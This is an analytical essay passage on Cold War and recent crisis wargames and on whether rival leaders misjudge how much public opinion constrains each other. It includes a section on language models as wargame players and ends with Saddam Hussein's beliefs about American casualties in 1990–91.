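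The teams also had few other ways to learn about each other. They could exchange only formal notes and hot-line messages, which Control screened, so a Blue diplomat could not informally ask a Red politician how worried the government was about the next election. Averch and Lavin thought that Control blocked information real governments would have had, and that this made some of the teams' lasting misperceptions of each other seem too artificial. They recommended using games to find questions worth studying but doubted that games alone could support conclusions about real crises.

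### What the MIT game lost

Lincoln Bloomfield, who directed political games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used ten teams in his first game, in 1958. For the second, in September 1960, he kept only an American and a Soviet team and had them respond to a revolt against a pro-Western government in a poor country. The control group consisted of two umpires and five consultants. One consultant supplied the reactions of several other parts of the world and helped decide what would happen if anyone went to the United Nations.

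In *The Political Exercise*, Bloomfield (1961) wrote that he had cut back the other countries to keep attention on the two superpowers and that this "went too far". The players needed much more information about the other great powers and the region around the revolt. The country in revolt also had no team, so the players could find out what its people would accept only by asking Control.

The umpires also had a plan to study the use of military force, but both teams kept avoiding a confrontation. So on the second night the umpires moved the game's calendar forward by thirty days and told both teams that their positions would collapse unless they at least considered sending troops. A player who had predicted that world opinion would keep both powers out would have been right until then.

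Bloomfield also told the Soviet team to behave as the Kremlin probably would, but told the American team not to feel limited by how the administration of the day would react. This was useful for finding new policies, but it would make the game a poor test of whether each side understood the other's constraints, because the organisers had deliberately loosened the American team's.

### Other ways to supply a public

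One remedy is to have people other than the umpires play the public. Bloomfield relayed a proposal for a third team to represent the country in revolt or its neighbours, and one of his players suggested that Control publish a "world newspaper" overnight. In the Carra game, four people could write the newspapers, call strikes and organise marches without knowing either cabinet's plans. But they would probably behave like a single character with strong opinions, and they would want something to do, whereas real voters spend most of a crisis thinking about other things.

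Averch and Lavin considered adding more teams but thought it unpromising, because Control would have to coordinate many more moves and messages. They preferred to wait until a third country became important, then either add a player with limited information to represent it or ask a specialist what it would do.

A designer can also replace judgment with a fixed rule. Opposition to war in Carra might start at 60 per cent, rise by 3 points for every hundred deaths, and bring down the government at 80 per cent. The public would then react the same way in every game, so researchers could compare results. But the designer has to choose the numbers, and experts disagree about them. A designer who follows John Mueller would make support fall as casualties accumulate, while one who follows Christopher Gelpi and his co-authors would make it fall mainly when the war seems to be going badly, so their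 Red teams would face quite different pressures in the same war. Players can also exploit a rule they know, for example by stopping when opposition reaches 79 per cent. Blue has little left to misjudge if it can read the rule, but if the rule is hidden, the game tests how well Blue guesses the designer's numbers.

Control could instead survey real people about the game's events, which would probably improve on the umpires' guesses, at least for the United States. The American professionals whom Joshua Kertzer and his colleagues studied expected NATO's backing to affect public support only about a fifth as much as it did, and umpires drawn from the same group might do no better. But survey respondents have only read a paragraph about a war and haven't lived through weeks of news and funerals. A poll also measures only opinion, so someone would still have to decide how much the prime minister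 cares about it.

Regional specialists may know more about how public opinion constrains a rival's leaders. *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear-Armed Adversaries* (Buchanan, Kearney and colleagues, 2026) described a game that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory held in February 2026, with experts playing Russia, North Korea and China. The scenario included a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and a Chinese nuclear strike on an American carrier group. Participants argued that China's leaders would need a story of success to tell at home, which umpires without specialist knowledge might have missed. But they had low confidence in their assessments of Xi Jinping. An expert who believes that Xi fears nationalist anger will tend to play China as if he does, and the game will then seem to confirm the belief.

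American opinion affected this game largely through the players' assumptions. The president had committed himself to avoiding nuclear war, and participants thought the public would probably demand retaliation for the carrier. They concluded that he could do little except continue the war at about its existing level. That may be a good prediction, but nothing in the game could test it. Afterwards, participants listed public opinion, demands for revenge and the possible replacement of leaders among the things they understood too poorly. They also worried about France, which had no player and might have retaliated on its own with nuclear weapons after Russia sank the French aircraft carrier.

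Designers can also leave the public out on purpose. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, reported a game about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, with 580 players in 115 teams. The teams had no opponent, nobody judged the results of their moves, and the scenario did not overtly include allies. Every team faced the same second crisis whatever it had done in the first, so the researchers could compare teams directly. Many players nevertheless wrote that they needed international support. One team hoped to gain leverage over its enemy by telling a better story about who had started the crisis. Players evidently bring strong beliefs about world opinion to a game even when its designers include almost nothing about it. But this game did not simulate world opinion, so it couldn't show whether those beliefs were right.

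### Whether role-play predicts real decisions

A game with an invented public might still be useful if its players end up making the same decisions as the real parties. For example, when the New Zealand government split up its electricity generator in 1999, a private competitor, Contact Energy, had its executives play the managers of the new firms. The players behaved so differently from what the executives expected that the company ignored the result. A manager later said that events had turned out as they did in the exercise.

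Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of forecasting the outcomes of six real disputes, which were disguised so that participants would not recognise them. Some participants read about a dispute and guessed how it ended, while others role-played the people in it. Green also asked experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, for their forecasts. The role-players reached the real decision 64 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the game theorists and 28 per cent for the participants who guessed.

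J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, thought this comparison was too favourable to the game theorists. *Assessing Game Theory* (Armstrong, 2002) looked only at the disputes in which role-players with conflicting roles interacted. For these disputes, role-play was right in 61 per cent of forecasts and game theory in 28 per cent, no better than chance. Armstrong was hardly neutral, since he had long studied role-playing and at least three of Green's six disputes came from his own earlier research.

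Later results were similar. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, found that role-play was right 62 per cent of the time across eight disputes, compared with 31 per cent for game theorists and 32 per cent for students who guessed. Five of the eight disputes came from the earlier work, so this was only partly a new test. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, reported 60 per cent accuracy for groups of novices who role-played nine disputes. They recommended this over the common advice to imagine oneself in the other person's position. Part of the benefit may come from having to deal with someone who responds.

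These are impressive figures for such a cheap method, but they don't apply easily to Velmark and Carra. Green's six disputes included artists seeking government money, American football players bargaining over pay and nurses on strike. Students probably know more about how employers and workers behave than about how cabinets behave when marines have landed. The number of disputes matters more than the number of forecasts, because dozens of groups can forecast an easy dispute correctly without much skill. Participants also chose from a list of possible decisions, as *Role Play Works* explained, whereas a foreign ministry first has to think of the possibilities.

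The studies also scored only the final decision. If a Red team kept its patrol in place because its players enjoyed being stubborn, that would count as a correct forecast, since the real prime minister did the same, but it would not show how voters constrained her.

### Language models as players

Organisers can now fill the teams with language models and run many games. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that they found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models also could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. A player with that weakness would treat a prime minister who fears her voters the same as one who ignores them.

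Payne then had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Before each move the models assessed their opponent and predicted what it would do, and together they wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning. No public, parliament or ally acted in these games, so the reasoning may be less useful as a record of beliefs about a rival's politics than its detail suggests. Domestic and world opinion appeared only in the briefings, which stayed the same throughout and mostly described pressure to stand firm. In one scenario, for example, three allies had said they would reconsider their security ties if the leader backed down.

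The models sometimes explained a rival's behaviour by its politics. In one game, Claude noticed that GPT-5.2 repeatedly threatened more than it carried out, and wrote that its "young, inexperienced leadership is trapped by domestic constraints". Claude expected weakness, pressed on and won, and Payne called the assessment devastatingly accurate. Claude predicted GPT-5.2's behaviour correctly, but was probably wrong to attribute it to pressure from the public. Claude's briefing described the other leader as young and inexperienced, but it also said that he was under great pressure to look strong and that his advisers profited from confrontation. Nothing in the game made fighting unpopular with his voters. Payne suspected that GPT-5.2 held back because of its training, in which human raters reward models for harmless answers.

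A similar explanation failed in another game. Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threats suggested "internal constraints on nuclear use", though it added that desperation might override them. It expected GPT-5.2 to make a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion. Instead, GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities unless Claude surrendered. "Internal constraints" might not refer to politics. Two remarks in so much text show that a model can bring up a rival's domestic politics without an umpire raising it, but not how often models do this or how much weight they give it. Newer models have since replaced all three.

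In the Livermore game, by contrast, participants played the United States on their own before the workshop, while models played its enemies and allies. Over 106 complete games, the models playing the enemies rarely escalated, unlike most of Payne's models. Buchanan and colleagues reported that the models treated the conflicts as a matter of regime survival when playing Russia or North Korea, and as long-term competition with the United States when playing China. The organisers had supplied the models mainly with the laboratory's own workshop materials and a reading list, so how they portrayed Chinese politics may depend a good deal on the laboratory's choice of reading.

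Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argued that games between models provide data about models but little about people. They thought that models learn an exaggerated picture of nuclear resolve because governments advertise their determination in public and discuss their doubts in private. A leader's fear of her voters is often private too, so models might underrate it. But models are also trained on an enormous amount of text about elections and protests, which could make them overrate it in democracies, and only testing them can settle the question.

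Panda and Reddie would rather use models to help Control write news reports, answer players' questions and judge unusual moves. A model could write Carra's newspapers faster than three umpires could. It could also simulate a thousand voters answering a poll. But Blue would then be estimating how the model represents Carra instead of how the umpires do, and a table of a thousand invented answers might look much more trustworthy than it is. Organisers could first check the model against surveys of real people, for example by testing whether an endorsement from NATO moves its simulated Americans by about the 19 points that Kertzer and his colleagues measured. They would have to use surveys published after the model was trained, because it might otherwise reproduce results from its training data.

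### Measuring the error directly

A game can measure how far players misjudge each other's constraints without creating a realistic public. Before each move, Control gives both teams the same two imaginary polls from Carra. In one, 40 per cent of voters oppose fighting over the island, and in the other 60 per cent do. Red privately writes down the chance that it would fight in each case, and Blue privately writes down what it thinks Red would do. The drop in Red's answer between the first poll and the second directly measures how sensitive Red is to public opinion, and the drop in Blue's answer measures how sensitive Blue thinks Red is. The teams then answer the same questions about Velmark.

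| | Chance of fighting if 40% oppose it | Chance of fighting if 60% oppose it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red's answer about Red | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| Blue's answer about Red | 70% | 35% | 35 points |
| Blue's answer about Blue | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Red's answer about Blue | 50% | 35% | 15 points |

Blue overestimates Red's sensitivity by 25 points, and Red overestimates Blue's by 5. Blue's error is much more likely to affect its actions. If 60 per cent of Carra's voters oppose fighting, Blue thinks Red will probably give way, but Red expects to fight. A second pair of polls, on how many voters would punish the prime minister for giving up the island, could measure the binding effect in the same way.

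Percentages are better for players' answers than a scale from "not constrained" to "very constrained", because players may mean different things by "very". The umpires should not see the answers until the game is over, or they might adjust the news to match the answers.

One game would be weak evidence, because five people in a room soon start to think alike and in effect provide only one observation. Suppose that in 20 games Blue overestimated Red's sensitivity by 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The true average error would probably lie between about 3 and 21 points, which would be fair evidence that these players tend to overestimate it. The groups should also take turns playing Velmark and Carra. If they overestimate the sensitivity of whichever country they are playing against, the error comes from being a rival, but if they overestimate Carra's sensitivity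 even when playing Carra, the briefing on Carra is probably the cause.

Red may be wrong about itself. Researchers could check by showing half the Red teams only the 40 per cent poll and the other half only the 60 per cent poll, and counting how many in each group fight. This takes far more games. If 14 of 20 teams fought in the first group and 12 of 20 in the second, the drop would be 10 points, with a margin of error of about 29 points either way. Even with 115 teams split between the two groups, as many as Schneider and her colleagues had, the margin would be about 17 points.

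Asking players about voters may also make them consider voters when they otherwise would not have. The researchers could test for this by asking some teams only after the last move and checking whether those teams had played differently from the rest.

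## What the records of crisis games show

The best-known Cold War crisis games had no such questionnaire, so evidence on whether teams overrated each other's sensitivity to public opinion has to come from the teams' moves, the organisers' reports and what players said afterwards. None of the published accounts described below reports that a team overrated how far voters or allies constrained its rival. The clearest statement about public opinion, from a 1966 Pentagon game on Vietnam, was about a team misjudging its own public.

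### Red's letters to Blue's allies

In RAND's three European games, Blue played the United States and Red played the Soviet Union. The players were RAND analysts, including Daniel Ellsberg and Alexander George. In the games set in northern and central Europe, Red took territory by force or tried to change the legal status of Berlin without American consent. In the game set in southern Europe, Red tried to exploit a quarrel between two smaller countries. Blue had weaker local forces in all three games, and either superpower could still have devastated the other after suffering a nuclear attack.

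Red repeatedly wrote to America's main allies, according to Averch and Lavin. It warned them that a local clash could spread, and asked them to urge Blue to retreat or at least reduce its commitments. Red must have thought that Blue would listen to its allies at least somewhat, or the letters would have been pointless. Red also answered Blue's moves with similar or smaller ones, which let it tell the world that Blue was the aggressor.

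Blue refused to negotiate until Red had restored the previous situation, and showed that it was willing to escalate. Once it was clear that Blue would make very large sacrifices, Red seemed ready to calm the crisis or withdraw. Red seems to have discovered that it had overrated Blue's sensitivity to world opinion.

But Control usually had the allies stay silent or waver, so Blue may never have faced the pressure that Red hoped for. Red could have been right about how Blue would respond to united allies and wrong only about whether they would unite. Red may also have underrated how much Blue cared about the outcome. Blue's players believed that giving up even a small piece of territory would signal weakness and shift the balance of power in Europe. Red consistently refused to accept that Blue had more at stake than Red did.

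Blue sometimes made moves meant to look irrational, so that Red would fear what came next, but Red tended to dismiss them as bluff. Averch and Lavin thought a democracy would find it hard to follow a deliberately irrational foreign policy. If Red's players reasoned the same way, they were relying on a belief about Blue's domestic politics, but the account doesn't include their reasons.

Blue made the opposite mistake about Red. After Red had matched several small moves, Blue concluded that almost nothing short of a large escalation would move Red, and it escalated sharply without testing Red's intentions any further. Yet Red was usually willing to settle for small political gains. If rivals generally overrated each other's sensitivity, Blue should also have made Red's mistake of thinking that outside pressure could move its opponent.

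We would expect this difference if visible disagreement makes open societies look easy to restrain. But Americans played the Soviet leaders in these games. Averch and Lavin admitted that Red teams usually can't reproduce Soviet values, and they knew of no real crisis in which the Soviet Union had persisted as long as Red did. Blue may have judged the stubborn Red players fairly well but learned little about real Soviet leaders.

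### Misunderstandings at MIT and Camp David

The MIT game of September 1960 was about a revolt in a poor country. The American and Soviet teams had seven players each. Before the revolt, the rebel leader had asked the American ambassador for support, and the ambassador had refused. The Soviet Union backed the rebels as soon as the fighting started. The country's head of government called the revolt a Soviet conspiracy and appealed to Washington for help.

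Bloomfield called the misunderstandings between the teams one of the game's most intriguing results, and he worried that a more streamlined format would eliminate them. One player said the game had shown how long a team could follow a strategy that its enemy didn't understand well. The teams never met during play, so neither could ask the other. But Bloomfield did not explain in his progress report what they misunderstood, and he mentioned no error about either country's public. He recommended that teams in later games finish by writing down their view of the other side's capabilities and intentions, which would have made such errors much easier to study.

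Bloomfield thought the game raised the question of how the Soviet Union might use world opinion to embarrass the United States into commitments, perhaps even of troops, that would eventually damage its political standing. A Soviet team with this strategy would use opinion to draw the Americans into a conflict, whereas Red in the RAND games used it to try to make them leave one.

MIT had run nine games by the end of 1964, with 148 senior players. *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (Barringer and Whaley, 1965) reports answers from 82 of them, who rated games from 0 to 6 for ten uses in research and policy planning. They gave the highest score, 4.2, to finding unexpected policy options. Predicting how other countries would react to American policies scored 3.4, tied for the lowest.

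One player called some of the teams' assumptions about how people would react "primitive", but thought that many officials who made such assumptions in real life were less sophisticated than the players. Several players wanted more research on how people in other societies react, or foreigners on the teams. These players evidently doubted their ability to judge a foreign public, though none said in which direction they thought they had erred.

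In September 1961, a month after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, Thomas Schelling ran a game about Berlin at Camp David, the president's country retreat. Alan Ferguson, who was involved, later said that the most striking result was how hard it had been to get a fight started. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who knew Schelling's games well, remarked that the crisis showed how realistic the games were. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, cited this remark as evidence that wargames can resemble real crises. But a team may avoid a fight because it fears nuclear war, its allies' anger or its own voters, and we can't tell from either man's comment which of these mattered at Camp David.

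### Vietnam before and during the war

Public opinion comes up much more often in the Sigma games. The Pentagon ran ten of these games, all on Southeast Asia, between 1962 and 1967. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force.

The 1962 game described in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) began with a crisis in Laos and spread to Vietnam. Red's players expected to outlast Blue, the American side. They said afterwards that "our objective was to win even though it might take years", and that Blue seemed to want only not to lose. One lesson quoted in the paper was that American troops sent into such a war would be there for some time. It is unclear whether Red was thinking of American voters when it judged Blue's resolve. If it was, the game is a poor example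 of a team overestimating its rival's sensitivity to public opinion, because Americans did eventually tire of the war.

The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes a game that about 45 people played from 6 to 9 April 1964. Blue represented the United States and South Vietnam, Red represented North Vietnam and the Viet Cong guerrillas, and Yellow represented China. In a scenario dated that July, North Vietnam's leader, Ho Chi Minh, flew to New York in peasant clothes and addressed the United Nations in fluent English. He showed photographs of women and children killed by American bombs. Some of the photographs were fake, but in the scenario millions of people were impressed and shocked.

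This made world opinion a problem for Blue, but the scenario's writers had already decided how the world reacted. Mark Moyar, a historian of the war, noted in the Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a recorded panel discussion, that publicity received a lot of attention in Sigma, whereas real officials were mostly thinking about how bombing would influence North Vietnam. The organisers of the April game concluded that the American strategy would need strong support from the public and Congress. Their warning was about Blue's own public, so it gives no evidence of what Red believed.

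The Pentagon ran another Sigma game that September, without a Chinese team. By mid-April 1965 in the scenario, the United States had bombed North Vietnam and was watching for signs that the North's leaders would call off their offensive. There were none, and the Viet Cong attacked more often than before.

Blue relied on bombing throughout the series. Schneider and Ganz write that Blue hoped to lower Viet Cong morale and ultimately make the regime crumble. In the games, Blue overestimated how far the suffering of a rival's people and soldiers would constrain its leaders. The director of one of the 1964 games thought that North Vietnam could probably absorb any punishment South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids.

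The Sigma games therefore contain some evidence that Blue overrated how much a war would restrain its rival. But low morale among guerrillas is different from public opposition to a war, since soldiers may fight badly for a government they support. Even civilians who hate a war may be unable to stop it. Red's endurance also depended on how its players and the umpires imagined North Vietnam. In the RAND games, by contrast, Red seemed to expect too much from pressure on its opponent, so the two series aren't evidence of a mistake that both sides regularly make.

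The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* records a three-move game held from 26 to 30 July 1965, the week President Johnson announced that he was sending many more troops to Vietnam. The players were officers from lieutenant colonel to major general and civilians of similar rank.

More senior officials returned for the game described in the *SIGMA I-66 Final Report*. The game ran from 13 to 22 September 1966 and explored ways to de-escalate the war. Afterwards the umpires, known as Control, wrote that, from the American standpoint, "public opinion might play a more dominating role" than the US team had indicated. They thus thought the American players had underrated how much their own public would constrain them, but they did not say that the US team had misjudged North Vietnam's public or that Red had misjudged America's.

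However, a team's mistake about itself can look like its rival's mistake. Suppose a sharp fall in public support would lower the chance of the United States fighting on by 30 percentage points. The US team predicts a drop of only 10 points, while Red correctly predicts 30. A researcher who compared their answers would conclude that Red had overestimated American sensitivity by 20 points. People who think they are less easily swayed than others would regularly produce this result. The 1966 comment is therefore a good reason not to assume that a team describes itself accurately.

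The last two Sigma games ran at the same time, from 27 November to 7 December 1967. By then the organisers wanted to explore how to settle the war rather than win it.

### How officials received the warnings

George Ball, the under secretary of state, and John McCone, the director of the CIA, recorded that the games had made them less confident about bombing and escalation. In 1964 Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks on North Vietnam when a recent game had shown that they would not work.

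Other officials, including LeMay, Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, attacked the games as useless or biased. Critics complained that they gave too little weight to air power. McNamara thought they put too much emphasis on human emotion and too little on rational calculations of damage. That objection would also apply to anything the players said about public opinion. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to Johnson.

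H.R. McMaster, a historian and former national security adviser, told the Hoover Institution panel that Bundy considered the results too pessimistic. He also said Bundy wanted to keep the war's objective vague so that the president would have more flexibility in domestic politics if the United States failed to achieve it. Bundy seems to have treated public opinion as a difficulty the president could manage, while the games' organisers saw public support as something the strategy needed.

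The games have since become famous for their accuracy. In one of them, American marines landed at Da Nang on 26 February 1965, ten days before the actual landing. The close match is weak evidence of the players' foresight, because organisers who worked in the Pentagon may have written the calendar with real plans in mind. Accurate warnings about American opinion are also poor evidence that the people who gave them understood opinion in Vietnam.

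### Nuclear strikes in a 1973 game

The most direct statement that two teams misread each other comes from a later Pentagon game, played from 26 November to 14 December 1973. In the *SCYLLA III-73 Quick Look*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's summary for the secretary of defense, the organisers wrote that each team had partly misjudged the other's intentions and the meaning of its overtures. Neither could predict precisely how the other would respond.

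In the scenario, set in 1976, Iran had invaded Iraq and the Soviet Union had sent two divisions into Iran. Blue, playing the United States, did not have enough conventional forces nearby to save Tehran. It authorised 85 nuclear weapons for use against Soviet troops and supply routes in Iran. Blue's players ordered the strike expecting it to cause serious concern at home and abroad, but they gave that little weight compared with the danger of Soviet control of the Middle East.

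Red paused its advance and began an intensive propaganda campaign against the United States. It planned to resume its conventional attack after 48 hours and seize Tehran. Red hoped the Americans would think they had won and would find it difficult to use nuclear weapons again once Tehran had fallen. But Blue thought the pause meant that American firmness was making the Soviet Union back down. When the advance resumed, Blue authorised another 118 nuclear weapons and used all but one of them.

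The propaganda suggests that Red expected world opinion to make Blue's next strike harder. If so, Red overrated Blue's sensitivity to it, and this is probably the best example of the error in any of these games. But Red was also trying to deceive Blue and to move faster than Blue could respond. The summary doesn't explain why the fall of Tehran was supposed to make a nuclear strike difficult. Red's players may have been thinking of world opinion or of the city's residents.

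Blue made a different mistake, underrating how hard its strikes would make it for the Soviet Union to retreat. Its second strike left Red's players feeling that they couldn't back down without losing face, and they became more determined. They attacked five American aircraft-carrier groups and Guam with nuclear weapons. The summary describes the problem in terms of the Soviet Union's prestige as a superpower and doesn't mention Soviet citizens. Red offered a ceasefire after deciding that it had not lost face, and it proposed to negotiate with Iran instead of the United States.

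### What restrained players, and who they were

Players in earlier games were much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used records of American political-military games to find out why. The players feared nuclear retaliation, but some also worried about their reputation or thought conventional weapons would work better.

Ludvik's review of Pauly's article gives figures for 26 games held from 1958 to 1972. Players mentioned deterrence in 12 of the games, the limited practical value of nuclear weapons in 9, reputation in 8, ethics in 3, and the danger of setting a precedent in 1.

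In nearly a third of these games, players gave fear for their country's reputation, a form of sensitivity to world opinion, as a reason for restraint. But players in each of those games also gave other reasons, so the records can't show that concern for reputation would have been enough on its own. Players gave only deterrence as a reason in five games, and only practicality in the Sigma game of April 1964. Ludvik also thought that about a quarter of Pauly's classifications were debatable.

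Pauly sorted the players' remarks into five categories, none of them for domestic opinion, so a player's fear of voters might not appear in the figures. The study also focused on why Americans restrained themselves. To test whether they overestimated the restraint on their rivals, a researcher would have to count how often Blue expected Red to hold back to protect its reputation, then check what Red's players said about it.

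The contrast with the 1973 game may be largely due to that game's design. The organisers wanted to create and evaluate nuclear options, and in their scenario the president had already asked for plans to use nuclear weapons in Iran. Players who refused would have defeated the purpose of the exercise.

Mandel (1977), in *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises*, examined perceptions between teams more directly by comparing how teams saw themselves with how others saw them. This is the kind of comparison needed to test the claim about opinion. He drew on unclassified RAND and MIT games with professional players, games he ran with students at Yale, and his experience directing two games at the CIA. The Yale games were designed to replicate one of the CIA games, which concerned a dispute between China and Vietnam over islands.

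Students with expert knowledge produced similar results to other students, and the Yale games resembled the professional ones. Mandel concluded that researchers may not always need professional players. He thought that distorted images of other countries came from deep-seated beliefs, which a game could reveal but would not remove. If he was right, researchers could use inexpensive student games to study how people misjudge a foreign government's constraints, and run enough of them to get a reliable average.

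Pauly found, however, that senior players in his games were much more cautious about nuclear weapons than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s. The two findings are compatible, since people can see a rival in much the same way and still differ in how much risk they will take. A student game might therefore be a reasonable way to study what Velmark's cabinet believes about Carra's voters, but a poor way to predict whether the cabinet would leave its marines on the island.

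### Recent games

Later games have added little evidence about public opinion, partly because their designers were often interested in something else. The Washington think tank CSIS (2024) published games about nuclear weapons in a war over Taiwan, in which the players were military commanders who could recommend nuclear strikes or a negotiated settlement. The designers minimised political factors to concentrate on military ones. Schneider and Ganz thought that recent Taiwan games resembled Sigma in warning of a long and costly war for which the American side's own public was unprepared.

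The experts in the Livermore game of February 2026 did discuss public opinion on both sides. They expected it to bind both governments and make the war harder to stop, whereas Red in the RAND games had hoped it would make its rival give way. But no Chinese leader was there to correct the experts' view of China.

### What the archive can support

The surviving records are a small and uneven sample. As of 1965, the Pentagon usually held three or four senior or cabinet-level games a year, along with others for less senior officers. At that rate it would have held 30 to 40 senior games in a decade. Of the 73 items in the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative Collection*, only 20 are game reports, and ten are withdrawal sheets, which archivists put in place of documents they have removed.

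Secrecy may affect which games researchers can study more than which remarks they can read in them. According to Pauly, declassifiers reviewing these files usually withhold real military information, such as what a weapon can do, and release the players' discussions. In the summary of the 1973 game, for example, declassifiers removed the number of nuclear weapons Blue fired in its first strike but left in a prediction of public concern. A comment about voters is therefore fairly likely to remain in a file if the government releases it.

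The organisers also decided what to include in their reports. Pentagon organisers left out speakers' names so that players would talk freely, but this means readers can't tell whether a remark about allies came from a diplomat or an artillery officer. An organiser interested in nuclear targets may also have left out a long argument about Congress. Still, organisers sometimes reported results that were unwelcome to their sponsors. The Sigma organisers worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff and recorded that bombing had failed in the games.

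Red players have sometimes disagreed with the organisers about what a game showed. After a large American naval game in 2001, the Red side blamed its failure partly on the design's assumption that domestic and international politics would favour Blue. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002), a memorandum on another big exercise, a senior member of the Red force complained that the organisers had twice changed the rules on operating hours because, they said, they had too few people to run the game around the clock. He thought this had kept Red from testing Blue's ideas properly. Similar limits could keep a Red team from appealing to Blue's voters or allies.

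The most serious problem is that Americans played Red in these Cold War games. They had read American newspapers all their lives, so they probably understood how far opinion constrained Blue much better than Soviet or Vietnamese leaders did. Blue's players could test their judgments of Red only against colleagues acting as foreigners. If both teams wrongly believed that Moscow paid no attention to its allies, Blue would have predicted Red's behaviour correctly, and the record would show no misperception.

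## What leaders believed about the other side's public in real crises

Real crises involve actual leaders rather than people playing them, as in the Cold War games. But few leaders record what they think of a rival's voters, and fewer still let historians see those records. A convincing case needs evidence of what a leader believed, how constrained the rival actually was, and how the belief affected a decision. Iraq comes closest to providing all three, because Saddam Hussein taped many of his meetings and American forces captured the tapes after invading in 2003.

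### Saddam Hussein and American casualties

On 25 July 1990, eight days before Iraq invaded Kuwait, Saddam summoned April Glaspie, the American ambassador. According to the Iraqi transcript in The New York Times' *Excerpts From Iraqi Document on Meeting with U.S. Envoy* (1990), he told her that American society "cannot accept 10,000 dead in one battle". The State Department declined to comment on the transcript's accuracy, but Glaspie's cable to Washington records much the same remark. Cole (2011), in *Glaspie Memo Vindicates Her, Shows Saddam's Thinking*, took the remark as a clue that Saddam did not fear an American response because he thought the memory of Vietnam had paralysed the United States.

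The remark is weaker evidence than it looks, because Saddam had a reason to exaggerate American weakness. He was arguing that Iraq had protected the Gulf states from Iran in the 1980s and deserved their gratitude, and he said American troops could not have stopped the Iranians without nuclear weapons. He also told Glaspie in the same conversation that the United States could attack Iraq with aircraft and missiles.

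Saddam may also have thought that the American government didn't care about Kuwait. Glaspie told him that it had no opinion on Arab disputes such as the one over Kuwait's border. ADST's *A Bum Rap for April Glaspie* (2016) describes how critics later blamed her for permitting or even encouraging the invasion. Cole rejected the charge because Glaspie had also asked Saddam why he was massing troops. But if Saddam took her words as permission, he didn't need to assume anything about American voters. In a taped meeting a few weeks before the invasion, his advisers worried about how Arab governments and peoples would react.

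The evidence is much better for the months after the invasion, when Saddam had to decide whether to leave Kuwait. *A Survey of Saddam's Audio Files 1978–2001* (Woods, Palkki and colleagues, 2010) includes a transcript of a meeting on 7 August. Saddam predicted that foreign outrage would fade and asked what Western consumers would do if oil reached $50 a barrel. He also thought the Americans could do little except bomb, and that aircraft had never settled anything.

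In late October or early November 1990, Saddam Hussein's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told him that Americans would skin alive a president who brought corpses home at Christmas, so he did not expect a war to begin between mid-November and the New Year. But Aziz also warned that George H.W. Bush might attack a few days before the congressional elections, because people feel more patriotic when a war starts and the Republicans could gain seats.

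Taha Yasin Ramadan, another senior official, doubted that Bush would take such a risk, since a war would not be over by election day. Saddam asked whether a president could go to war if both houses of Congress opposed it, and whether Bush might postpone the elections if he expected to lose them. Saddam had forbidden his intelligence services to analyse American politics, telling them it was his speciality, so nobody was likely to correct him.

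Not all of Saddam's colleagues counted on American weakness. *Iraqi Perspectives Project Phase II Um Al-Ma'arik (The Mother of All Battles)* (Woods, 2008) quotes one participant in a November meeting who took comfort from the peace movement in Europe and America and from what he saw as a crack in the economic sanctions. Ramadan agreed that international opinion was moving towards peace. But Saddam warned that the Americans might attack at Christmas because nobody expected it. His deputy, Izzat al-Duri, thought they might stay for three or four years if they decided their basic interests were at stake.

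American opinion did restrain Bush to some extent. FPRI's *Gulf War I* (2009) describes getting involved in Kuwait as not very popular with Americans, who remembered their embarrassing retreat from Beirut after 1983. In January 1991 the Senate authorised force by only 52 votes to 47. But Bush wrote in his memoirs that he would have ordered the attack even if Congress had refused. Some American forecasts of casualties ran into many thousands, so he wasn't relying on a victory with few casualties. Saddam correctly believed that many Americans disliked the idea of this war, but he overestimated how much that would matter to the president.

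Iraqi leaders were still counting on American casualties when the ground war began on 24 February 1991. One official spoke of inflicting 5,000, and Saddam interrupted to say "Five hundred." Another said Iraq would win if it lost one man for each American, and Saddam replied that he had told the army four for one. The ground war lasted four days, and fewer than 150 Americans died in combat in the whole conflict.

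As a result, nobody found out how Americans would have reacted to 10,000 deaths. Saddam may have judged their reaction correctly but overestimated his army's ability to kill that many. By February his military error was probably the more serious one, so better knowledge of American voters would not have helped him much.

It is also uncertain how much his view of Americans kept him in Kuwait. In October 1990 he told a Soviet delegation that Iraqis would rather die than withdraw and that any retreat would be a crushing defeat at home and among Arabs. A leader who believed this might have stayed even if he thought American opinion was irrelevant. But he had reason to exaggerate the danger of retreat to diplomats who wanted him to leave, and on 22 February, after five weeks of bombing, Iraq agreed to a Soviet plan for withdrawal. His belief about casualties was probably one of several reasons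 he stayed.

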